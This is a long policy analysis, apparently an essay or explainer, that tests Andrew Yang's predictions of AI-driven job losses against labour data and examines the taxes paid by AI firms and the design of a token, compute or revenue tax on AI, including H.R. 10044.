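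McCrory found even less of an effect when he compared workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate with workers whose jobs contain few. Unemployment had not risen any faster in the first group. Unlike Yang, he didn't expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher by July 2027. McCrory's employer sells AI and would rather not be blamed for unemployment, but he was contradicting his own boss, and other people have found the same pattern. Erika McEntarfer, a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, said in June that joblessness seemed to be rising faster in the jobs least exposed to AI, according to HRD America's *The hidden AI jobs effect in the latest labor statistics*. Software developers were still gaining jobs. In August unemployment rose in the broad category that includes them, but one month of data for a category that large could easily be noise.

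### Why layoff counts can be too high

The most widely quoted numbers on AI and jobs come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. It adds up the job cuts employers announce and records the reasons they give. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts between January and November 2026, or 21% of the total, according to International Business Times' *Nearly 700,000 US Job Cuts Were Announced In 2026* (2026). That was 160% more than in the same months of 2025. But employers announced 41% fewer cuts overall, and the cuts blamed on AI are less than 1% of the layoffs the Labor Department counts.

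The monthly figures also vary widely. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. A few large companies can cause swings this large, so a single month's total is poor evidence of a trend.

Employers probably blame AI too often. A chief executive sounds better saying that the company is using AI to become more efficient than admitting that it hired too many people in 2021. People can also lose their jobs because of spending on AI, even if AI does none of their work. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said in April that the money for these roles was going to AI whether or not AI was replacing the people in them. If a company fires 500 people to pay for chips, those cuts will show up in the count even if no software does their work. The count also relies on announced plans, and CME Group, which runs financial exchanges, warns that it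 doesn't separate cuts planned for the near future from those planned for much later.

Employers blamed AI for about 55,000 of the more than 1.2 million job cuts announced in 2025, according to figures from JPMorgan Chase. Scripps News' *Andrew Yang predicts AI could eliminate half of white-collar jobs* reported these figures alongside Yang's forecast and the bank's view that AI was not yet having a material effect on total employment.

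### Why they can also be too low

A company can shrink without laying off anyone. If 10% of its 1,000 employees leave in a year and it replaces none of them, it will have 900 employees, but Challenger's layoff count will not include the 100 lost jobs. Yang's phone company, for example, uses AI instead of hiring junior analysts and engineers.

This kind of shrinking would fit the current job market, in which employers are firing and hiring few people. New claims for unemployment benefits averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest four-week average on record according to Goldman. Employers hired only 3.4% of the workforce in September. Slow hiring has other possible causes, including high interest rates and economic uncertainty, so it is more useful to compare companies that use AI heavily with companies that don't. Goldman made a version of this comparison in late 2025. It found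 no link between AI and employment across the whole economy, but companies that discussed AI in connection with their workforce had cut job openings more sharply than others, according to Fortune (2025).

Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger of Harvard found something similar in 2025 using the job histories of 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. After firms adopted generative AI, they employed fewer junior workers than comparable firms that hadn't, while senior employment kept growing. The difference came mainly from slower hiring rather than firing.

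The best-known study of young workers came out the same year. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to follow employment by age and occupation. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations had not suffered a similar fall. Rising interest rates could also explain the pattern, because they rose sharply in 2022 and hit tech companies, which employ many young people in exposed jobs. The researchers therefore compared more and less exposed workers within the same firm, since a bad year for the whole firm would affect both. That helps a lot, but it doesn't rule out that firms in trouble cut junior programmers first for reasons unrelated to AI.

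Goldman examined more than 800 occupations in August 2026 and found the same concentration. City AM reports that the pressure on hiring was strongest for entry-level workers and small across the labor market as a whole. The effect was severe in some industries. American call centers employed 39% fewer people than their earlier trend implied, according to a summary by Kelly Education, though comparing employment with the trend would also count any jobs lost to overseas call centers as AI losses. In the arts, International Business Times cites the economist Joseph Politano, who linked the loss of 200,000 creative jobs over four years to AI.

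These findings expose a weakness in McCrory's test. The government classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had one isn't counted in any occupation. Unemployment by occupation can therefore look fine while firms stop hiring beginners. In October, 778,000 of the unemployed were looking for their first job, though most of them would have been looking in any year. The Miami Herald puts unemployment among Generation Z at 8.3% in June, about twice the national rate, but that was also roughly true of young people long before generative AI.

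So far, the evidence supports Yang's prediction about graduates much better than his prediction about their managers. He expected companies to fire mid-career workers "in droves" and thought middle managers were the most vulnerable because they cost more. Researchers have mostly found companies not hiring 23-year-olds. Yang may still be right that older workers suffer more once they lose a job. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that workers aged 35 and over suffer most after losing a job to AI, and that people who lose AI-exposed jobs need about five weeks longer to find another.

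### The wave may be waiting for a recession

The strongest reason to take Yang's numbers seriously is Goldman economist Joseph Briggs's October estimate that AI could displace up to 9% of American workers, reported in Lichtenberg's *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026). That is about 15 million people, slightly more than the bottom of Yang's range. The estimate has risen from 6–7% in August 2025.

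But Briggs spreads the 15 million over a decade, and he counts people who have to leave their current jobs and find new ones. Yang predicts that the total number of jobs will fall. The table converts the main numbers into jobs per month, taking "millions" to mean at least two million and "several years" to mean five.

| Source | What it counts | Jobs a month |
|---|---|---|
| Yang, by August 2027 | Net loss of office jobs | 111,000 or more |
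| Yang, over several years | Net loss of office jobs, low end | 233,000 |
| Briggs, in Lichtenberg | Workers who must change jobs, over a decade | 125,000 |
| Peng, in Fortune | Jobs lost where AI replaces people | 25,000 |
| Peng, in Goldman Sachs | The same, minus jobs AI adds | 16,000 |
| Challenger, in International Business Times | Announced cuts blamed on AI in 2026 | 13,000 |

To meet even the loosest version of Yang's deadline, AI would have had to eliminate office jobs about seven times as fast as Peng's net estimate, starting in February. It evidently didn't, so it would now have to eliminate them even faster.

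A recession could speed up automation considerably. In several decades of data, Briggs found that companies mostly automate when business is bad. Falling sales give managers a good excuse for unpopular reorganizations they have put off for years. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady while the economy grew, then dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and never recovered. In 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose.

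This gives Yang's chain reaction a more plausible trigger than the stock market. It also makes today's stable figures weaker evidence against him than they look, because they come from an economy that is still growing. But Goldman doesn't forecast a recession in 2027. It expects one more year of low hiring and low firing before AI has a larger effect. If that is right, Yang's deadline is too early, though it is unclear by how much.

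### Trucking

Yang has predicted job losses from automation too early before. In 2018 he told The New York Times that self-driving vehicles would put a million truck drivers out of work within a few years, and that this alone would be enough to cause riots. In *The War on Normal People*, published the same year, he cited a Morgan Stanley estimate that automated freight would save $168 billion a year, including $70 billion in labor costs. He reasoned that companies would succeed in automating freight because the savings were so large.

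Instead, the number of heavy-truck and tractor-trailer drivers grew from about 1.8 million in 2018 to about 2.07 million in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Trucking companies did cut jobs after 2022, but because of a slump in freight. The biggest single loss came when Yellow, an old and indebted carrier with 30,000 employees, went bankrupt in 2023. Several companies developing self-driving trucks also closed or gave up. Starsky Robotics shut down in 2020 and Embark in 2023, and Waymo shelved its trucks in 2023 to concentrate on taxis.

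Aurora Innovation began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston in May 2025 with nobody in the cab. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, although the software still drove. The company planned to run a newer model without observers in 2026 and to have hundreds of driverless trucks by the end of that year. Federal rules limit a human driver to 11 hours at the wheel before a long break, so a driverless truck that runs almost around the clock might do the work of two or three people. Even 500 such trucks would replace at most about 1,500 drivers, or less than 0.1% of the total.

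The number of jobs at risk is also smaller than Yang used to suggest. He often spoke of 3.5 million truck drivers, a figure that includes delivery van drivers. In a 2020 study, Maury Gittleman and Kristen Monaco pointed out that drivers also secure loads, inspect their vehicles and deal with customers, and that long highway trips are much easier to automate than local deliveries. They estimated that self-driving trucks might eliminate 300,000 to 400,000 jobs, which would still be a disaster for many small towns. Jobs in parcel delivery are growing, with couriers and messengers gaining 71,000 between February and October 2026.

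Yang now expects AI to remove office jobs before trucking jobs, which makes more sense than his old order. Once a model can draft contracts, every law firm in the country can subscribe to it the same day. A trucking company has to buy a driverless truck, and someone has to show that the truck can carry 40 tons safely at highway speed. Americans buy roughly 250,000 heavy trucks a year, so even if every new one were driverless starting tomorrow and replaced one driver, it would take about eight years to replace the two million people who drive them now.

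## Do the largest AI firms pay too little tax?

Checking Yang's second premise, the "nowhere near commensurate" complaint that Moneywise quoted, requires knowing how much tax these companies pay and what share of AI's value they keep. Annual reports give a fair idea of the tax, but nobody has a good estimate of the share, and Yang hasn't offered one.

Yang treats the biggest AI companies as one group, although their tax positions differ widely. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have been losing money. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia earn large profits, partly from advertising, shopping and ordinary software.

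### Developers without profits

The federal corporate income tax is 21% of a company's profit. Ramzanali writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay none because they aren't profitable. Outsiders can now check this for Anthropic because it filed to sell shares to the public in October.

Most of Anthropic's recent losses were accounting charges. It lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 on revenue of $16.3 billion, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026), and $72.4 billion of that loss was an accounting charge. Investors held notes they could convert into shares, and as Anthropic became more valuable, it had to record a larger debt to them, though no money left the company. A similar charge made up $34 billion of the $42 billion loss in 2025, according to Dina's *'We must pay Google the difference'* (2026). Charges like these generally don't reduce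 taxable income, so the operating result is a better guide to what Anthropic might owe.

By that measure Anthropic is close to breaking even. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, then an operating loss of $567 million in the third on revenue of $17 billion, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The loss included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made about $1.4 billion, and a 21% tax on that would be roughly $300 million. Ramzanali's description is right for now but could soon be out of date.

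Even then, the first tax bills may be small. A company can use past losses to cancel up to 80% of its taxable income in a later year. Anthropic spent only $482 million on equipment in the first half of the year because it rents most of its servers, and the servers' owners take the tax deductions for buying them. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic will now buy some of the chips itself. It will then also have the deductions for those chips, perhaps just as it starts to earn steady profits.

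### What the profitable companies pay

The most widely quoted figures for the largest AI firms come from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a liberal research group. The table uses ITEP's *Corporate Tax Avoidance* for four of the companies. Nvidia's rate is calculated from its $123 billion of American profit and the $6.8 billion of tax breaks in ITEP's *Six Companies Reaped Record-Setting $83 Billion in Federal Tax Breaks Last Year* (2026).

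| Company | U.S. profit, 2025 | Federal tax rate | Shortfall from 21% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $144.4 billion | 7.9% | $19.0 billion |
| Nvidia | $123 billion | about 15.5% | $6.8 billion |
| Microsoft | $100.9 billion | 2.4% | $18.7 billion |
| Amazon | $89.0 billion | 1.4% | $17.5 billion |
| Meta | $79.4 billion | 3.6% | $13.9 billion |

Together the five companies paid about $37 billion in tax on $537 billion of profit, or just under 7%. Amazon's profit rose by 45% in 2025 while its federal tax bill fell from $9 billion to $1.2 billion, according to the news site Quartz. These figures give Yang's argument some support.

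Nvidia doesn't fit Yang's argument well. It sells chips to the other companies, so it has profited from AI more directly than any of them, yet it pays by far the highest tax rate. The others pay lower rates largely because they spend so much on equipment and research, which qualify for tax breaks in any industry. The 706 profitable corporations in ITEP's *After Two Rounds of Trump Tax Cuts, Corporate America Paid Less* paid an average rate of 10.4%, and Disney, CVS and United Airlines paid nothing.

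ITEP calculates tax rates from annual reports, dividing the "current" federal income tax a company discloses by the American pretax profit it reports to shareholders. The tax and the profit are based on different rules. As EconoFact explains, accounting rules are meant to convey how well a business is doing, while the tax code defines taxable income according to what Congress wants to tax and when. ITEP has little choice but to combine the two, because corporate tax returns are confidential. However, the result can be hard to check. In Fortune (2019), the tax researcher Mary Vernon said she had struggled to match ITEP's numbers to the financial statements she looked at.

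"Current" tax also leaves out tax that a company has put off. Amazon reported an overall rate of 19.6% for 2025, which under accounting rules includes state and foreign taxes and tax it expects to pay later. Yang was talking about what companies are paying now, so ITEP's 1.4% is closer to what he meant, though Amazon may still have to pay the tax it has put off.

### Writing off a server in one year

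A company that buys long-lasting equipment normally deducts the cost from its taxable profit over several years. Since January 2025, American companies have been able to deduct the full cost in the first year, and the tax law Congress passed that July made this permanent. Before the change, the share they could deduct immediately had gradually fallen to 40%.

Suppose a firm earns $10 billion before deducting the cost of servers, and buys $8 billion of them. With immediate write-off, it pays $420 million in tax this year, on $2 billion of taxable income. Without immediate write-off, it would deduct the cost on the ordinary five-year schedule for computers, which allows 20% in the first year, 32% in the second, and the rest over the next four. The Joint Committee on Taxation (2025), Congress's tax estimators, describes this schedule in a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren. In the table, the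 firm earns $10 billion every year and buys no more servers.

| Year | Tax with immediate write-off | Tax on the ordinary schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $420 million | $1,764 million |
| 2 | $2,100 million | $1,562 million |
| 3 | $2,100 million | $1,777 million |
| 4 | $2,100 million | $1,906 million |
| 5 | $2,100 million | $1,906 million |
| 6 | $2,100 million | $2,003 million |
| Total, before rounding | $10,920 million | $10,920 million |

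The firm pays the same total tax either way. It saves $1.34 billion in the first year and pays it back over the next five, so the write-off works like an interest-free loan from the government. The loan is worth about $137 million if the firm would otherwise pay 5% interest, or $208 million at 8%. That is 2 or 3% of the price of the servers, a useful discount but far smaller than the first-year saving.

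A firm can postpone tax for longer if it keeps buying servers. If it bought $8 billion of them every year, it would always have about $3 billion in postponed tax, and that balance would grow if it increased its purchases each year. The largest AI firms are doing roughly this now. They would have to start paying the postponed tax if the building boom ended, possibly while their profits were also falling.

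About two-thirds of the tax savings that ITEP lists for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft is tax postponed. About $45 billion comes from deducting equipment and research costs sooner, and about $23 billion comes from other breaks that don't reverse later. The lists are incomplete, so the two-thirds share is approximate. The year was also unusual, because the 2025 law let companies deduct leftover research costs from 2022 to 2024 all at once. That probably explains part of Meta's $12.6 billion saving on research, which ITEP's *Bigger Corporations, Bigger Tax Breaks* calls the largest one-year benefit from a single tax break that ITEP has ever recorded.

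The permanent tax breaks are harder to defend as mere delays in paying tax. Alphabet saved $3.9 billion through a lower rate on income from foreign customers. Meta saved $3.9 billion through the research credit, which it claims even for data center equipment, according to ITEP's *Meta's Outlandish Tax Breaks for AI Data Centers*.

A minimum tax is supposed to limit how far the largest companies can reduce their tax bills. Since 2023 they have had to pay at least 15% of an adjusted version of the profit they report to shareholders. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Meta Tax Giveaway $16 Billion Less Thanks to Biden-Era Law* describes how the rule reduced Meta's gains from the 2025 law. But companies may subtract the equipment write-off before calculating the minimum, and the Treasury has since loosened the rule further. According to Faler (2026), in *Corporate Tax Payments Plunge As AI Feasts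 on New Incentives*, Meta told investors in April that the Treasury's change alone had saved it billions.

Faler also reports that federal corporate tax payments were down by 25%, or $96 billion, after falling 15% the year before. AI spending is a big reason, but its exact effect is unclear because many companies had just finished paying a one-time tax on overseas profits under the 2017 tax law, and tariff refunds have also affected the figures. Matt Gardner of ITEP told Faler that the idea that companies were building data centers because of the tax breaks "doesn't pass the laugh test". If he is right, the government is in effect lending companies money to build data centers they would have built anyway.

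### Does the corporate tax miss AI's biggest profits?

Michel argues that no new tax is needed because existing taxes already reach unusually large profits from AI. The write-off weakens his argument less than it might seem to, because it effectively exempts only an ordinary return. When the firm deducts $8 billion of servers, the government gives up $1.68 billion in tax. If the servers bring in $8.4 billion a year later, an ordinary 5% return, the tax is $1.76 billion, which only gives the government its money back with 5% interest. If they bring in $16 billion instead, the tax is $3.36 billion. The government therefore taxes the profit above an ordinary return at the full 21%. If AI becomes as lucrative as Yang expects, the corporate tax should collect a great deal from it.

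Michel's argument is weaker when companies borrow. A firm that buys the servers with a 5% loan also deducts $400 million of interest. Its tax in the ordinary-return case falls to $1.68 billion, and the government gets its money back a year late with no interest. The tax code is then subsidizing the data center, and Brookings' *The tax code already has an AI policy* criticizes it for this. The permanent breaks also weaken Michel's argument, since they reduce the tax on large profits as well as ordinary ones.

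### How much of the value they keep

Yang's claim depends heavily on what "value" means. If an accounting firm replaces a $60,000 bookkeeper with $5,000 of software, the software provider's revenue is $5,000. At Anthropic's second-quarter costs, about $2,400 of that would pay for computing. At Anthropic's third-quarter adjusted profit margin of 15%, which excludes the cost of paying staff in shares, the provider would keep $750. The accounting firm would keep $55,000 until competition forced it to lower its prices, which would pass some of the money to its clients. Not all of the $55,000 is new value, because part of it used to be the bookkeeper's pay.

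A company's share value also differs from its current profit, because investors pay for profits they expect later. Press reports put Anthropic's target valuation at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion in a year when it was roughly breaking even. Its founders and early investors may already be extremely rich, but they owe no federal tax on the gain in their shares until they sell. Someone who measures the value AI companies capture by these fortunes will find any corporate tax bill too small, and will probably want to change the tax on capital gains.

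The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had captured about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. He found that profits mostly hadn't risen along with productivity, as they should have if innovators had kept most of the gains. Competitors caught up and prices fell, so customers got nearly all the benefit. If the same share applied to AI, companies earning $100 billion a year from it would be leaving about $4.4 trillion a year for everyone else.

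However, an average over half a century is weak evidence about a handful of companies. Few rivals can afford to train a leading model, and Nvidia's $123 billion profit shows how much a dominant supplier can keep. But AI developers seem to be competing on price. According to Nolan, price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

Yang's phrase covers both the value AI generates and the value the companies keep, but only the second is a sensible measure of what they should pay in tax. If a company kept 2.2% of the value it created, a 3% tax on all of that value would exceed its profit.

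### The tax other people pay

AI companies also produce tax revenue that doesn't appear on their own tax bills. Michel points out that shareholders pay up to 23.8% on dividends and on gains when they sell. Together with the 21% corporate tax, this makes a top combined rate of about 40%. Employees also pay tax on their shares. Meta saved $4.3 billion in tax by deducting stock pay at a higher value than it had recorded as an expense, which implies about $20 billion of extra deductions. Its employees generally owe income tax on that same $20 billion, often at rates above Meta's 21%. The accounting firm pays tax on whatever it keeps of its $55,000.

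Iselin and Nunn (2026), in *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax*, estimate that rapid AI growth could add up to $216 billion, or 3.3%, to federal revenue by 2030. But they find that the gain would be about twice as large if workers kept their present share of national income. So AI could increase federal revenue and still leave the government with a smaller share of the growth than usual.

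Michel's 40% is also a top rate that many investors don't pay. Steven Rosenthal and Lydia Austin of the Tax Policy Center estimated in 2016 that only about a quarter of American corporate stock was in taxable accounts. Most of the rest belonged to retirement plans, foreigners and nonprofits. When Amazon pays 1.4% and the shareholder is a pension fund, the tax on the shareholder doesn't make up for the low tax on the company.

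States give up revenue too. Ramzanali lists sales tax exemptions and property tax reductions for data centers among the policies that have helped pay for the AI boom. Virginia's sales tax exemption alone cost $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the state legislature's auditors. The sales tax in northern Virginia is 6%, so the exemption saves a company $480 million on $8 billion of servers. That is more than twice what the federal delay is worth in the example above, and the company never pays it back. Economists generally dislike sales taxes on business equipment, because the tax gets built into prices and customers then pay sales tax on those higher prices. But it is hard to see why Amazon should be exempt when the accounting firm pays sales tax on its laptops.

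### A new tax or a better corporate tax

Yang is right that several of the largest AI firms pay very little tax now, but this is a better argument for fixing the corporate tax than for adding a special tax on AI. A 3% tax on revenue would have taken $510 million from Anthropic in a quarter when it had an operating loss. It would not have changed the low tax on Meta's advertising profits or Amazon's retail profits.

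Congress could stop companies from combining the write-off with deductions for interest, narrow the research credit, or restore the minimum tax. If Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had been taxed at 15% of their American profits in 2025, they would have owed about $62 billion instead of $18 billion. But much of the extra $44 billion would have been later taxes collected early, so Congress couldn't count on it every year. Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Warner want to curb the investment breaks for data centers, which would leave the breaks in place for most companies that use them. Technology companies claimed only about a fifth of corporations' accelerated equipment deductions in 2022.

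Broader tax reform has a precedent. In 1982, after President Reagan's first tax cuts, large profitable corporations paid an effective rate of 11.2%, about as low as today. Congress closed many of the loopholes in 1986, and by 1988 the effective rate was 26.5%, even though the official rate had fallen from 46% to 34%, according to ITEP's *Interactive*.

The case for a special tax is stronger if AI developers spend many years growing without reporting a profit, as Amazon did in its early days. Their owners could become very rich while the companies paid almost no income tax. Anthropic's recent results make that look less likely than it did a year ago, but its plan to buy its own chips could postpone its tax bills again.

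## What exactly would be taxed: chips, computing time, tokens or revenue

To tax AI as Yang urges, Congress could tax at least four things: the chips that run AI models, the time the chips spend running them, the tokens the models process, or the revenue companies earn from AI. Progressives have suggested taxes ranging from one on tokens to one on the energy data centers use, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). Other governments are also finding an AI tax hard to define, as Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* reports.

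### Four ways to tax AI

| What Congress taxes | Who pays | What the tax office measures | Easiest way to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Owners of chips and data centers | Purchases, or the value of the equipment | Buy chips that fall just outside the legal definition |
| Computing time | Data center operators, or developers who rent from them | Chip-hours, calculations or electricity | Do the computing abroad |
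| Number of tokens | AI providers | Usage logs | Change what counts as a token |
| AI revenue | AI providers | Sales records | Sell AI as part of something else |

Equipment is the easiest to find, because a data center is hard to hide and its owner has an invoice for every chip. An equipment tax would also reach a company that runs AI only for its own use, which a sales tax would miss. Senator Mark Warner chose this approach for a temporary fund to help workers change jobs. The U.S. Senate's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (2026) would tie the funding to AI infrastructure "rather than taxing artificial intelligence usage or innovation directly". The tax would still fall partly on innovation, because developers need chips to build better models.

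Congress would have to define an AI chip, since similar chips render video games and model the weather. Chipmakers could design around any definition. In October 2022 the United States set technical limits on the chips Nvidia could sell to China. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering the A800, a slightly weaker version that met the limits.

A tax on computing time depends on how much work the chips do. A new chip does far more in an hour than an old one, so researchers usually suggest counting calculations, known as floating-point operations or FLOPs, instead of hours. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) argue for token taxes in *Position* but accept that a FLOP tax may be easier to audit. They object that a FLOP tax shrinks as software improves. In their example, a model writes the code for a website in 1,000 tokens, and its developer then finds a way to produce the same tokens with half the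 calculations. The FLOP tax falls by half, although the model is doing just as much of a web designer's work.

Their own tax has a similar weakness. It is a percentage of the price, so if the developer passes the savings on to customers, the token tax on the website falls too.

Electricity is simpler to measure than calculations because most data centers already have a meter. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants a tax based partly on data centers' energy use, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). A data center that generates its own power would need a separate meter. Like a FLOP tax, an electricity tax would miss models that companies train abroad. Companies can train models wherever it is cheapest because nobody is waiting for an answer during training.

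Revenue is the most familiar of the four to a tax office. Companies already track their sales, and a company that wants to attract investors has good reason not to understate them. But it is hard to decide which sales count as AI sales. Suppose a software company charges $30 a month for a package of office programs that includes a chatbot. A 3% tax on the whole package would be 90 cents. If the company assigns only $5 of the price to the chatbot, it would owe 15 cents. It is even harder to identify the AI revenue of a search engine that answers questions for free and makes its money from advertising.

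Ramzanali lists a token tax and an AI revenue tax as separate options. The "token tax" Yang endorses is a revenue tax under that classification.

### What Amodei proposed

The 3% figure goes back to an interview Dario Amodei gave in May 2025. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he "floated" a tax under which perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model would go to the government, to be "redistributed in some way". He said the tax was obviously not in his economic interest but would be "a reasonable solution to the problem" of mass job loss. He also said that taxes on people like himself, and maybe on AI companies specifically, would have to be part of the answer.

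In March 2026, Yang wrote that at least one of the companies was "literally asking for it". That overstates Amodei's position, because he called a tax reasonable but didn't ask Congress to pass it. Anthropic has been more cautious in its official documents than Amodei was in the interview. Its *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (October 2025) said taxes on compute or tokens "deserve serious study", even though they would reduce the company's revenue and profit. It also said the ideas it listed weren't necessarily Anthropic's positions.

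Amodei has since become less specific about the tax. In a January 2026 essay, he favored progressive taxes, either general or aimed at AI companies. He also made "a pragmatic argument" to billionaires, quoted in Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026), that they should support a well-designed tax or they would get a badly designed one. In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for a basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for labor. He didn't mention a token tax or a rate, so Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* is accurate in saying that he only floated the idea.

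Anthropic's own economic policy framework, published the same month, sorts policies into three tiers by how badly AI hurts employment (Anthropic, 2026). The first is for unemployment of about 5%, the second for about 10%, and the third for unemployment above historical peaks. Unemployment was 4% in November. The framework lists levies on AI use, "measured by tokens, compute, or revenue", only in the third tier, as possible revenue sources alongside capital gains and consumption taxes, and the company writes that it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies". Anthropic says it is willing to pay its fair share, but the framework does not commit it to supporting a 3% tax now.

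Yang also says a 3% tax would preserve millions of jobs, a claim Amodei didn't make. In the interview, Amodei presented the tax as a way to spread wealth. In his June essay, he suggested other measures to slow job losses, including tax incentives for employers that avoid layoffs and insurance for workers who have to take lower-paying jobs.

Yang could find firmer support elsewhere in the industry. In April, OpenAI proposed taxes on automated labor and on the returns from AI, according to Axios. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company was willing to pay a 10% tax on its AI tokens. But when Osmonbekov asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether they supported the AI taxes before Congress, neither replied.

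### A percentage or a fixed sum

Suppose a provider sells one million tokens for $10, enough for about 2,500 of the accounting firm's letters. A 3% tax on the price would be 30 cents. Congress could raise the same amount with a fixed tax of 30 cents per million tokens, but the two taxes work very differently when the price falls or the provider changes how it counts tokens.

| | Tax at 3% of the price | Fixed tax of $0.30 per million tokens |
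|---|---|---|
| One million tokens at $10 | $0.30 | $0.30, or 3% of the price |
| The price falls to $1 | $0.03 | $0.30, or 30% of the price |
| The price stays at $10, but the provider counts the same text as 500,000 tokens | $0.30 | $0.15, or 1.5% of the price |

When the price falls to $1, the percentage tax yields a tenth as much per token, so the provider has to sell ten times as many tokens for the government to collect the same amount. The fixed tax still yields 30 cents per million tokens, but that is now 30% of the price. The fixed tax would fall hardest on buyers of the simplest models. It would double the price of a model that costs 30 cents per million tokens and add 1% to the price of one that costs $30.

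Token prices can fall much faster than in this example. Dave Friedman, a critic of the entrepreneur Mark Cuban's plan for a federal charge on each token, puts the fall at roughly two-hundredfold a year, according to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026). At that rate, tokens that cost $10 today would cost 5 cents in a year, and a 30-cent tax would be six times their price. The average customer's costs fall more slowly, because people keep switching to newer and more expensive models. But Congress would still have to revise a fixed tax constantly, and it hasn't raised the federal gasoline tax since 1993.

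The last row of the table shows Friedman's other main objection, that the companies paying the tax decide what a token is. Each provider uses software called a tokenizer to cut text into tokens. One tokenizer might treat "bookkeeping" as a single token and another as three. If a provider makes its tokens twice as long and doubles the price of each, its customers get the same amount of text for the same $10, but the provider owes half as much under a fixed tax per token. There are limits to this, because changing a tokenizer usually requires training a new model, and very large tokens make a model less efficient. But providers regularly train new models, and a tax would give them a reason to prefer larger tokens.

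This objection is strong against Cuban's charge but barely applies to a tax of 3% of revenue. Yang hasn't explained why he prefers a percentage to a fixed sum, but a percentage is much harder to game.

### How the government would collect it

Irwin and colleagues describe how governments could collect a token tax with the help of cloud providers, the companies that rent out the servers on which many AI models run. They chose cloud providers because these companies already record how much computing each customer uses and whether it is for training a model or running one. The system would work like this:

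1. A customer uses an AI company's model, and the cloud provider that runs it collects the number of tokens the AI company bills.
2. The cloud provider checks that number against its own records without looking inside the model.
3. If it can't confirm the number, it applies a standard charge based on the average number of tokens that this type of model uses. The standard would vary by language, since the same sentence can take more tokens in one language than in another.
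4. If it can't settle on a standard charge either, the AI company has to show outside auditors how the model produced its answers.
5. The cloud provider reports the tax to the government, and the AI company pays it.

The standard charge removes much of the incentive to underreport, since a company that reports too few tokens still pays tax on the average number. Norway set a precedent by taxing oil companies on a reference price, regardless of the price they report for a particular sale.

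The plan assumes that some AI companies will cheat and lists several ways they could. The same text can often be split into tokens in more than one valid way, so a company could bill its customer for a long version and report a short one to the government. It could also charge for an expensive model and secretly run a cheaper one. Models also generate text while they work through a problem, and the customer never sees most of it, so an outsider has trouble checking the token count.

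Nobody can reliably catch all of this yet. Irwin and colleagues call both the check in step 2 and the standard charge in step 3 unsolved problems, and accept that the government would have to rely on step 4 for now. AI companies would probably fight that step hardest, because it would expose trade secrets.

The cloud providers also have a conflict of interest. Google runs its own models on its own servers, so it would in practice be auditing itself. Google and Amazon have also both invested heavily in Anthropic, whose tokens they would be checking. Irwin and colleagues say the same rules would apply when one company is both the cloud provider and the model developer.

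A tax on revenue would require much less auditing of tokens, because invoices already show the amount to be taxed. If an AI company bills a customer $1,000, a 3% tax is $30 however many tokens the customer used. The tax office can check the AI company's reported sales against the AI expenses that its business customers deduct. Token counts would still matter when nobody pays for the service or when the government suspects that a price is artificially low.

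Irwin and colleagues' plan wouldn't do what Yang wants because it would tax only final consumers. An accounting firm could replace its bookkeeper with AI without paying the tax. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, writing for Brookings, also recommend exempting sales to businesses, so that the tax doesn't build up at each stage of production. Yang would have to reject that exemption, because employers are the ones replacing workers.

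### The tax in H.R. 10044

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, has turned the idea of an AI tax into a bill. In May, Casar (2026), in *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, proposed a tax based on both the number of tokens and the computing power behind them, so that companies couldn't lower their taxes by manipulating the token count. He also wanted a higher rate for AI used by big corporations than for AI used by individuals.

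Casar introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (H.R. 10044) in the U.S. House of Representatives on August 6, 2026, with Representatives Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee. The bill still calculates the tax in two ways, but one is now based on revenue instead of computing power. Companies that develop large general-purpose models or sell access to them would pay the larger of the two amounts. The starting rates are 2% of token value and 3% of revenue.

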